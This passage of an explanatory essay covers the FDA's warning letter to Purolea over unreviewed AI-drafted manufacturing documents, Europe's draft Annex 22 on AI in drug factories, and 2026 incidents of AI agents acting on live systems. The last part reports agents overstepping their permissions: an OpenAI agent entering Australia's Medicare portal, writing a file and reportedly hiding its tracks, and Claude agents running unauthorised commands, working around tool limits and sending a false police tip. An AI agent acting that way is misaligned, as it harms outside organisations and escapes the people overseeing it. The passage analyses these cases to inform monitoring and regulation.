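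Testing samples of the finished product usually misses rare defects. If one tablet in 1,000 is defective, a test of 30 tablets will find no defects about 97% of the time, and the factory can't test every tablet because most tests destroy them. A rubber maker will probably notice poor butadiene when it tries to use it, but a patient usually can't tell a bad tablet from a good one. The patient may become ill months after the factory made the tablet, with symptoms that a doctor could easily attribute to the original disease.

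## The drug maker that relied on an AI agent for its procedures

The law regulates how a drug factory works as well as what it sells, because patients can't judge a medicine's quality and tests of the finished product miss rare defects. The rules for how the factory works are called good manufacturing practice (GMP). Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI agents to help it follow them. FDA investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the agency sent the owner a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

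The owner told the investigators that the firm had used the agents to create specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A specification sets limits on the properties of an ingredient or product, such as its strength. A procedure describes how to do a job, such as cleaning a tank. A master record is the template that staff follow for every batch, so a step missing from it will probably be missing from every batch.

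The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she had not known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

### What validation and the quality unit are for

To validate a process, a firm collects what the FDA calls "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". Suppose a firm makes a cream that should contain 5% of an active ingredient. It mixes each batch for ten minutes, takes one sample from the middle of the tank and measures 5%. But ten minutes is too short to spread the ingredient evenly, so the cream contains 3% at the top of the tank and 7% at the bottom. The batch passes its test, even though many of the tubes filled from it are too weak or too strong.

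A firm that validated this process would sample the top, middle and bottom of the tank over several batches. It would find the problem, mix for longer and repeat the tests until every sample was close to 5%. The FDA's 2011 guidance divides such work into three stages: the firm designs the process, confirms that it works in commercial production, and keeps checking it for as long as it makes the product. *Guidance for Industry*, an earlier draft, explains that the firm has to control each step so that the finished product meets its specifications.

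A drug firm's quality unit approves or rejects ingredients, packaging and finished drugs, as well as every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also reviews production records for errors. Its authority comes from section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.22), part of the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). In a small firm the unit may be one person, which makes it harder to separate the review from the work being reviewed.

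The FDA treated the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), the paragraph on procedures and specifications. It cited 211.100 for the missing validation. That section requires written production procedures designed to ensure the drug's quality, and the quality unit must review and approve them.

### Why reading the documents was not enough

A missing step in a procedure is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong one because there is no sentence to question. If an agent wrote that staff should heat the cream to 400°C, most readers would object. But if it wrote clear, correct mixing instructions and left out validation, a reviewer could agree with every line and approve the document. Discussing Purolea in *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr argues that a professional-looking procedure can omit something as basic as validation with no sign of the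 gap.

Hubmayr's description of the case as automation bias doesn't quite fit, because the owner didn't know the rule and apparently had no other evidence that the agent was wrong. Being more sceptical would have helped only if it had led her to read the regulations or ask someone who knew them.

Suppose the rules require 50 things of a set of documents and the agent's draft covers 48 of them correctly. A reviewer who checks the draft for mistakes will find none and might reasonably call it 100% accurate. A reviewer who starts from the rules can find the gaps. If she knows 90% of the requirements, and what she doesn't know is unrelated to what the agent left out, the chance that she notices both omissions is

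0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

But if she learned the rules from the same agent, she will probably be unaware of the same two requirements, and her chance of noticing them falls to almost nothing. By the owner's account, this is roughly what happened at Purolea, which relied on AI both to write the documents and to identify the legal requirements.

In Ghafouri's experiment with clinical agents, the rule-based checker caught every skipped laboratory check, while the benchmark's own grader caught none. This supports starting from a list of required steps. The AI judges caught nearly all of the skipped checks, so a second model might also help a drug firm if someone asks it to compare the documents with the regulations instead of proofreading them.

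The regulations are hard to use as a checklist, however, because the FDA interprets two sections together as requiring process validation. Section 211.100 never uses the word "validation", while section 211.110 requires control procedures that "validate the performance" of processes that may make a product vary. A careful reviewer who compared Purolea's documents with section 211.100 alone, without knowing how the FDA interprets it, could therefore have missed the requirement.

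Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) recommends that people assemble the approved source documents before an agent drafts anything, and that an expert then check the draft against them. This should catch any missing material that the sources cover, but someone has to know which sources to include. A firm that had never heard of process validation might leave out the guidance on it.

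In NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, compliance consultant Asa Waldstein suggests a simpler test of whether staff can defend what is in a quality document and why it is there. This would expose a reviewer who had signed something she didn't understand. It would be less likely to expose omissions, because a person can explain every step in a procedure without noticing that one is missing. Waldstein also thinks AI is useful for explaining what a quality document should contain. That is close to the use that failed at Purolea, and it is safe only if someone checks the explanation against another source.

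### What the FDA requires if production resumes

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter. If it wants to start again, it must notify the agency first and correct all the deficiencies. If it uses AI for GMP work such as writing procedures, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

This requires prior approval of every document, even minor ones. The FDA did not specify how thorough each review must be, which leaves some room for the approach in Pharmaceutical Technology, which allows a lighter review for a training outline than for a master production record.

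Requiring the quality unit to clear the agent's outputs and recommendations might not have prevented the failure over validation. The agent did not mention validation, so there was no output or recommendation about it to clear. A quality unit that knew no more than the owner could also have approved every document in good faith.

Other parts of the regulations deal with this problem more directly. Section 211.25 requires firms to train the people who make drugs in the GMP rules that apply to their jobs. Section 211.34 requires consultants to have enough education, training or experience to give the advice a firm hires them for, and requires the firm to keep a record of their qualifications. An agent that tells a firm what the law requires is doing a consultant's job, but the FDA did not apply this section to Purolea's agent, and it is unclear what a firm would record as the agent's qualifications.

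The FDA cited 211.34 in recommending that Purolea hire a qualified human consultant to audit the whole operation and judge whether the corrections had worked. This is probably the most useful advice in the letter, because an outsider who knows the rules can look for things that nobody at the firm knew were missing.

The FDA asked Purolea to explain how it would verify that unexpired drugs already on sale met their specifications, since stopping production did not address them. Validation would have made this much easier, because evidence that a process is reliable also supports the quality of batches that nobody can now retrieve and test. Purolea would have to find other evidence, and the FDA had already judged its first response to the inspection inadequate because it lacked documentation.

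Pharmaceutical Technology points out that the FDA did not need a special rule on AI to reach its findings, while European regulators have drafted one for drug factories.

### How much of the failure was due to AI

Much of what the investigators found had no obvious connection with AI. They saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and the loading-bay door opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. Purolea released its products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Some of those ingredients were at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings around the world, though the FDA redacted the contaminant's name. The firm was also selling products for shingles and genital herpes without the required approval.

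Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that treating this as an AI story misses the point. He is right that a firm in this condition would have been in serious trouble even without AI. Drug makers also neglect validation when software plays no part. *Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations* describes an earlier FDA letter that criticised another firm's quality unit over its duties, including validation.

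But AI may have made the problem worse by giving the firm a full set of official-looking documents. Without them, the owner might have had to hire someone who knew the rules, or might have realised how little she knew. She might also have copied a template from the internet and ended up in the same position. We can't tell from the letter which of these is more likely.

It is also unclear how much the AI-written documents contributed to the other violations. The FDA found that the quality unit had failed to ensure that procedures "were established or followed". The agents may have contributed to that failure by leaving ingredient tests out of the procedures, but if the tests were included and staff ignored them, better documents would not have helped.

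Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, says in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) that the FDA doesn't seem to object to AI drafting. She thinks the problems were that nobody reviewed the work, it was "completely inaccurate", and nobody at the firm knew enough to notice. Her first and third points fit the letter well, but the FDA quoted no inaccurate passage from the documents, and its only specific example of overreliance is the missing advice about validation.

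Even that example rests on what the owner told the investigators, and she had a reason to blame the software. The FDA redacted what may be the product's name and did not report what she had asked it. She would have more cause for complaint if she had asked what the law requires before a drug goes on sale and got an incomplete answer than if she had asked for a batch record and got one. Richardson guesses that the firm used an ordinary commercial tool. The FDA calls it an agent, but the letter describes only drafting documents and giving advice, which a chatbot could have done.

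The FDA did not report that an agent had controlled equipment or released a batch, so the case provides no evidence about what happens when an agent runs a drug factory. The FDA also did not report that any patient was harmed, though harm remains possible because people may still have been using the products.

The case does show that an agent can cause trouble with very little autonomy. As far as the letter shows, people carried out every physical step at Purolea, and someone could have checked each document before using it. By the usual measures, this was a low-risk use of AI. The danger arose because nobody at the firm could tell whether the documents were complete, and limiting the agent's tools would not have changed that.

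### Whether it was the first letter of its kind

By NutraIngredients' count, this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, though some coverage, including *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, wrongly called it the first relating to AI. Two earlier letters, the FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) and *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), concerned companies that marketed AI software for diagnosing or screening for disease without the required authorisation. SeniorLife's website advertised "AI Agents for mobility and cognitive health", so agents were not new to the FDA's letters either.

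In those two cases AI was the product, whereas Purolea used it to run its business. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, draws this distinction, describing the Purolea letter as the first about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) adds that it was the first letter from the FDA's drug centre to identify AI as a contributing factor in a finding that a finished medicine broke the manufacturing rules.

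Global Key Solutions searched the FDA's warning letters and inspection records in April 2026 and found only five documents that mentioned AI. In each, AI was one of eight or nine observations, alongside more serious and better-established violations. These results suggest that headlines about a crackdown are overstated, but they are a poor guide to how many drug makers rely on AI as Purolea did. The FDA's account of Purolea's agents comes from what the owner told its investigators. If another firm didn't disclose its use of AI, an inspector could find the same gaps in its procedures and have no particular reason to mention AI in the report.

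## Europe's draft rule on adaptive AI in drug manufacturing

European regulators have drafted a rule for drug factories that, unlike the rules Purolea broke, is specifically about AI. It would bar some kinds of model from the most important work. The draft, *Annex 22*, is a six-page addition to Europe's GMP guide that went out for public comment in July 2025. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) working group of factory inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

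The rule could affect manufacturing well beyond Europe. Manufacturers that export to the EU have to meet its standards wherever they operate, as Drapeau notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026). Other countries may also adopt the annex through PIC/S, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from IFPMA, the drug industry's international trade body.

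### What counts as critical

The draft covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity (whether records are complete and accurate). This clearly includes software that accepts or rejects tablets and excludes software that tidies the wording of a training leaflet. A model that drafts a cleaning procedure for a person to approve is harder to classify, as Purolea's experience suggests. The engineering society ISPE (2025) complained in its comments that the draft never defines "direct impact".

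Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting group, has acknowledged the confusion. According to *Innovation and Regulation* (McGhee, 2026), an unvetted summary of a talk Alstrup gave in December 2025, the group was considering focusing on high-impact errors that are hard to detect. That would be an improvement, because a jammed tablet press stops the line at once, while a wrong impurity result may go unnoticed until patients fall ill.

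For critical applications, the draft allows only static models that always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use adaptive models (which it calls "dynamic"), models with variable outputs or generative AI for this work. They may use generative AI for other GMP work if qualified people are responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

The restriction makes sense if a test is evidence only about the system tested. Once a model's parameters change, the old results are for a different model. If a model can give different outputs for the same input, answering a question correctly once doesn't guarantee that it will do so again.

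### Testing a frozen tablet inspector

Suppose a company wants to replace the people who pick out cracked or discoloured tablets with a camera and a static model. Under the draft, it must first describe the tablets, the defects and any rare variations. An expert in the process must then set a pass mark at least as high as the human inspectors' current performance. This is hard because, according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes.

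If the human inspectors catch 90% of cracked tablets, the model has to do at least as well, and the test must be large enough to show it. A model that catches 19 of 20 cracked tablets scores 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. If it catches 285 of 300, the score is the same, but the plausible range is roughly 92% to 97%, which is entirely above the inspectors' rate. The company needs similar numbers for each important kind of defect, because a model with a good average could still miss most hairline cracks.

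Several experts or a laboratory test should confirm which of the test tablets are defective. None of these tablets may have been used to train the model, and its developers should never have had access to the test data. A company with too few staff to separate these roles may let someone who has seen the test data work on the model, but only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

The system also has to record which features of a picture led to each decision, for example with a heat map, and someone must review those features before approving the results. This can expose a model that gives right answers for the wrong reason. If the company photographed all its cracked tablets on a darker tray, the model might learn to reject dark trays. It would still pass a test that used photos taken the same way, but the heat map would highlight the tray instead of the crack.

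The model should have a confidence threshold, and the company should consider having it label very uncertain cases "undecided" rather than guess. A person could then inspect those tablets. This helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, which was often not true of the clinical agents in CliniCARE-Bench.

After the model goes into use, the company must assess any change to the model, the equipment or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. It must also monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs still resemble the test data. Static models need this monitoring too, because their inputs can change. For example, a failing lamp can make good tablets look discoloured.

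Frozen models can also fail without anyone noticing. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of factory incidents, and the quality team approved every rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but a packaging site used it too. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the incident low or medium, even when the rating should have been high. Each rating looked plausible, and Bhandari's team found the error only when it compared several months of results by site.

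### An inspector that learns from each batch

Now suppose that the tablet inspector keeps learning. It measures how dark each tablet is on a scale from 0 to 100. At the time of the test, its idea of a normal shade is 10, and it rejects any tablet more than 5 points darker, because a dark coating can mean that heat has damaged the drug. After each batch it updates its idea of normal:

new normal = 0.8 × old normal + 0.2 × average shade of the batch.

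A fault in the coating machine then makes each batch 0.5 points darker than the last. For simplicity, assume that all the tablets in a batch have the same shade. A frozen inspector would reject the whole of the eleventh batch, at 15.5, and somebody would look for the cause. The learning inspector never rejects anything, because its idea of normal follows the tablets. The gap between the two levels off at

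0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points,

which is only half of what it would take to trigger a rejection. By the twentieth batch the tablets have a shade of 20, and the inspector would accept anything up to about 22.5. It has drifted a long way from the model that passed the test, although no single update was large.

Learning would have been useful if a harmless new dye had caused the darker shade, because the frozen inspector would have rejected good tablets until someone retrained it. But the inspector's photographs don't show whether the dye or the heat is responsible.

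Bad labels can do damage more quickly. Suppose the inspector also learns from people's verdicts, and rejects hairline cracks as long as more than half of its examples carry the label "defect". It starts with 400 examples, of which 380 have that label. A new reviewer mistakes the cracks for harmless scratches and marks 50 per batch as acceptable. After k batches, the share labelled as defects is

380 / (400 + 50k),

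which falls below half after the eighth batch. The inspector then starts to accept every hairline crack. If people re-examine only the tablets it rejects, they will stop seeing these cracks, so nobody will supply the labels that could correct it.

A static model can also learn from bad labels, but it does so before the test, and the test's independently verified labels should expose the problem. Excluding adaptive models may have little effect for now, since IFPMA reports that most current manufacturing applications use "locked" algorithms.

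### Learning, variation and freedom to act

People debating the draft often conflate three properties of a model: whether it learns while in use, whether its output varies for the same input, and whether it chooses its own actions.

| System | Learns in use | Output varies for the same input | Chooses its own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen tablet inspector | No | No | No |
| Inspector that learns from each batch | Yes | Only after it has learned more | No |
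| Language model that rates incident reports | No | Usually | No |
| Language-model agent that investigates incidents | No | Usually | Yes |

An agent with fixed parameters can still be very hard to predict. Suppose a company asks one to find out why a batch had so many cracked tablets. In one run, it reads the maintenance log and finds a worn part in the press. In another, it checks the humidity first, finds that the room was slightly dry and stops investigating. If it can choose from four tools at each of ten steps, there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences of tool calls, before counting what it might write in each call.

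Making the output repeatable would not solve this. A company can set a language model to always choose the most probable next word, so that the same report nearly always gets the same answer. But a slightly different report could still lead the agent to take different steps. The draft excludes generative AI because it requires outputs to be repeatable. But since the exclusion names the technology, it would apparently still apply to a language model that met this requirement.

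The draft is also unclear about whether an agent that saves notes between tasks counts as a static model. The glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are final, which would include such an agent. But the section on scope describes static models as ones that do not adapt their performance by taking in new data, which would exclude the agent because it adapts by adding to its notes.

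The draft regulates AI models according to whether a company can test them, and it limits autonomy only indirectly. Drapeau observes that the word "agent" does not appear in it. An agent built on a language model is excluded from critical work because it is generative, however much autonomy it has. A language model would be unacceptable even if a chemist checked its every suggestion. But a controller like the one on the distillation column in Yokkaichi might be acceptable in a drug factory, even though it acts without human approval, if its parameters were fixed, its outputs were repeatable and it passed the tests.

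### The case for judging each use by its risk

Industry groups want the final rule to depend on the risks of each use. *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024), a paper by the European trade body EFPIA that predates the draft, proposed weighing the context, how much the AI controls and how involved a person is in the decision. ISPE argues that a split between critical and non-critical ignores the degrees of risk in between. It notes that international guidance on quality risk management, whose revision the EMA led, explicitly rejects such either-or thinking.

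Drug factories already rely on human inspectors, whose judgements vary, to check vials of injectable drugs. Klimas compares AI with these inspectors in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice*. In a Knapp test, inspectors examine the same set of vials repeatedly, and the company records how often they reject each one. If they reject a vial with a faint crack in seven of ten inspections, its rejection rate is 70%. An automated system can replace them if it does at least as well overall. Klimas would test AI models with variable outputs in a similar way, then retest them regularly.

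This is a strong argument against disqualifying a model just because its output varies. A model can be repeatable without being accurate, since a frozen model that misses one type of crack will miss it every time. The draft already requires a model to match the process it replaces, so it is hard to see why a model shown to do so should fail just because its few mistakes are unpredictable.

The comparison with people has limits, though. One model used on ten production lines has the same blind spots on all of them, as does a single agent that checks every site in a clinical trial. Klimas concedes that AI failures can be more abrupt and systemic than human ones, and that irreversible decisions to release a batch may need to stay off limits to AI. A Knapp test works because the task is always the same, and it would be much harder to assemble test cases for an agent that investigates any problem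 in a factory.

### The case for exclusion

According to McGhee, Alstrup worries most that language models state false information confidently and tend to answer when they should admit uncertainty. He described three options: keep the ban, allow the models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards. He doubted that people could review large volumes of AI output effectively, because they become less vigilant when the output is usually right. The experiments with doctors support that doubt.

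The draft relies on human review in some cases. If a model only advises a person, the company may test the model less, but must then monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. The company may also have to review every output. Drapeau argues that reviewers should have to show they can catch particular faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Passing such a test would be much better evidence of a reviewer's ability than a certificate from an AI course, but the test would not have helped Bhandari's client, whose reviewers approved ratings that looked reasonable individually.

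Drapeau also identifies four requirements in the draft that language models struggle to meet. A company that has never seen a model's training data can't show that the data excluded its test cases. A model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached the answer. The probability a model assigns to its words doesn't measure how likely they are to be true. And if a supplier hosts the model, the supplier may change it without the company's knowledge.

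These are better reasons for caution than variable output. They also suggest that the exclusion by name may be unnecessary. If the final rule applied its testing requirements to every model, most language-model agents would probably fail today, and any that passed would have justified their use. However, inspectors can easily enforce a ban, while a risk-based rule depends on companies judging their own risks honestly and on inspectors knowing enough to challenge them.

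### The workshop and the current status

The EMA told industry representatives in February 2026 that it had received about 1,300 comments on the annex (EMA, 2026). McGhee's figure of 5,600 may include comments on two related documents open for consultation at the same time. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents opposed a ban on specific technologies.

Before the workshop, Brendan Cuddy of the EMA, who chairs the inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) that the key task was to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact instead of whether its output varies (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). The agency then held an open session with experts on 30 June 2026 and a closed meeting of the drafting group the next day. Questions on the event's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, include how to validate an adaptive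 model, whether safeguards still work after the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and oversight.

The agency invited academics and other regulators as well as industry experts. But EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of three industry associations, EFPIA, ISPE and PDA, as the presenters for all six topics. They know how factories work, but they had mostly argued for a looser rule, so the drafting group would have needed to look elsewhere for the strongest case against loosening it.

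The EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to be public. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. The agency told industry in February that it expected publication by the end of the year, which now looks optimistic. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the ban on generative AI may soften, though the EMA has not announced a decision.

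### Approving future changes in advance

American regulation of medical devices offers a compromise between freezing a model permanently and letting it learn freely. A company can ask the FDA to approve a plan that describes future changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. UpDoc's clearance includes such a plan.

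Europe has a similar tool, the post-approval change management protocol, for changes to how a company makes an approved medicine. Cuddy told O'Connell that a recent revision of European law gives such tools a firmer legal basis. IFPMA suggests that these protocols could set performance criteria in advance for algorithms that update themselves.

With the tablet inspector, the company could let a copy of the model learn from each batch, but the copy would replace the working version only if it passed a fixed test with verified labels. If the test includes tablets with a shade of 16, the copy fails after the fifth batch, when its cut-off rises just above 16. The first tablets that are actually too dark appear six batches later. The test would also block the update that made the inspector accept hairline cracks.

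The draft rule excludes models that learn "continuously and automatically", and McGhee describes a static model as one that changes only through deliberate retraining. The draft may therefore already permit a model that stays frozen between updates, if people approve each replacement.

A fixed test protects only against the defects it contains, and it becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a company tries 20 inadequate versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

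1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The draft would help inspectors spot this because it requires companies to record how many times they have used their test data. The company also has to know when a change is coming. It can hold back an update to its own tablet-inspection system until the new version passes, but if a supplier replaces the language model behind an agent without notice, the new version is in use before the company can test it.

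## Agents that exceeded their permissions on live systems

A supplier may change the model behind a drug company's agent without the company knowing, and may not know what its own agents are doing. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing or using internally had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' live websites. The reported effects were small, but in the two cases with the clearest dates, the affected organisation learned of the actions about 12 weeks later, and only because the AI company told it.

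### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs an online portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to research public spending on medicine.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released through parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States) and retrieved public and non-public data.

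OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

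The test file is harmless, but it shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. In a hospital's record system, the same ability might let an agent place an order.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation". The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is only indirect evidence about products that a hospital could buy. But the task was ordinary research that a drug company might easily give an agent, and nobody had asked the agent to test a website's security.

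Some claims about the incident are harder to assess. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, as saying that the agent appeared to try to hide its tracks. If that is right, it is more worrying than the test file, because auditors depend on the traces an agent leaves.

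### Twelve weeks of delay

The delay had three parts, with different causes.

| Period (Australian dates) | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had documented it on 12 August | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew of it | 9 days |

OpenAI may have found the breach slightly before 12 August, which would shorten the first period and lengthen the second. Services Australia had not noticed anything. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after a separate incident in July. At one minute per run, checking just one billion would take more than 8,000 people a year, so most of the review must have been automated.

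According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited the next 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That seems clearly right, because Services Australia didn't need the full account to start fixing the portal. The weakness was apparently still there in mid-September, and someone with worse intentions could have found it in the meantime.

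The government was responsible for most of the last nine days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, accordingly examines how agencies escalate incidents and share information, as well as what AI companies should report. (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

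The government has accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that would enforce standards for companies with the most advanced models, including a requirement to report quickly when a model acts against its developer's intentions. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

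A reporting deadline would probably have shortened the 29 days, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently didn't know it had anything to report. The requirement may also not cover many medical agents. If it applies only to companies that develop the most advanced models, a hospital or start-up that builds an agent on one of them might not have to report what the agent does.

It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The inquiry also recommended looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make it easier to hold a company responsible when none of its staff intended the breach.

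### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases from the company's own testing and work. Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

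The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the secrecy makes the company's judgement hard for outsiders to check.

One of the organisations affected has spoken publicly. Anderson (2026) reports in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the agent filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

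The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the agent sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anyone can fill in the form, so this agent, unlike the Medicare agent, did not have to get past any barrier. It also did more or less what its instructions said. Much of the fault lies in combining such an open-ended instruction with access to the live internet, where an invented task can have real consequences.

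Anderson mentions another case, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Blocking the agent from submitting forms, in line with IMDA's advice, would have prevented this.

### What a search of the logs can miss

Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

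Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

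This is a much more thorough search than most organisations could manage, but finding four known incidents is a small test of it. If the search detects each serious incident with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability p⁴. Setting

p⁴ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.47, so the result is statistically compatible with a search that misses about half of all serious incidents. The four were also similar, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. An incident of a different kind might be harder to find, particularly for a reviewer that is itself a version of Claude.

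It is even harder to say how often agents exceed their permissions. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the agent had no apparent way to reach an outside system. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. That is about one in five, but the testers had set it a hacking challenge and switched off its cyber safeguards.

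A hospital considering an agent that books appointments would want to know how often an agent with real access, doing ordinary work, meets a restriction and goes past it. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of that rate. Nobody can calculate it from a list of known incidents, because the list leaves out undetected cases and the many times an agent stopped when it should have.

### When persistence becomes trespass

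The Medicare agent could not achieve its goal with the data it was allowed to see. It could also reach many websites, and nobody was watching it at the time. Changing any one of these conditions would have made the breach less likely.

The first is the hardest to change, because persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful. If the potassium agent's search of a chart fails because of a misspelt code, it should try another code, but if the search fails because the agent isn't permitted to see that patient's chart, it should stop and escalate. An agent that tries to get around both kinds of failure will do well on a benchmark where every refusal is a technical fault, but on a live system it may look for another way into the chart.

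Hospital software could make this easier by stating clearly when it has refused a request and why. It could also suspend an agent after several refusals and alert a person. This would not catch an agent that succeeded on its first attempt. It might have caught the one that failed at one government body before moving on to the next, but only if the agent's operator was counting the refusals, because neither body could see the whole pattern.

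### Agents that hospitals have not approved

Discussing the Medicare case with Coker, Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, said that if one of the best-resourced AI companies cannot see in real time that its agent is probing another system, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they have dedicated monitoring.

Hospitals may not know which agents they have. Bettelheim describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agentic AI in regular use, and another 44% were piloting or testing it.

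The 72% figure covers AI tools of any kind, not only agents, so some of these officials may have been thinking of a doctor who pastes notes into a chatbot. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security and benefits if hospitals are worried. Still, the figure is hard to dismiss because the respondents are the people who are supposed to know what is running.

An older case shows that an unnoticed agent can cause harm without breaking into anything. In 2024, a meeting agent made by Otter joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Such software is meant to record meetings and send summaries, but it should not have had access to this meeting, and the email went out before anyone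 could object.

This privacy breach was small, but it involved real patients, which is not known to be true of the Medicare portal case. It also required far less capable software.

### Stopping the action before it happens

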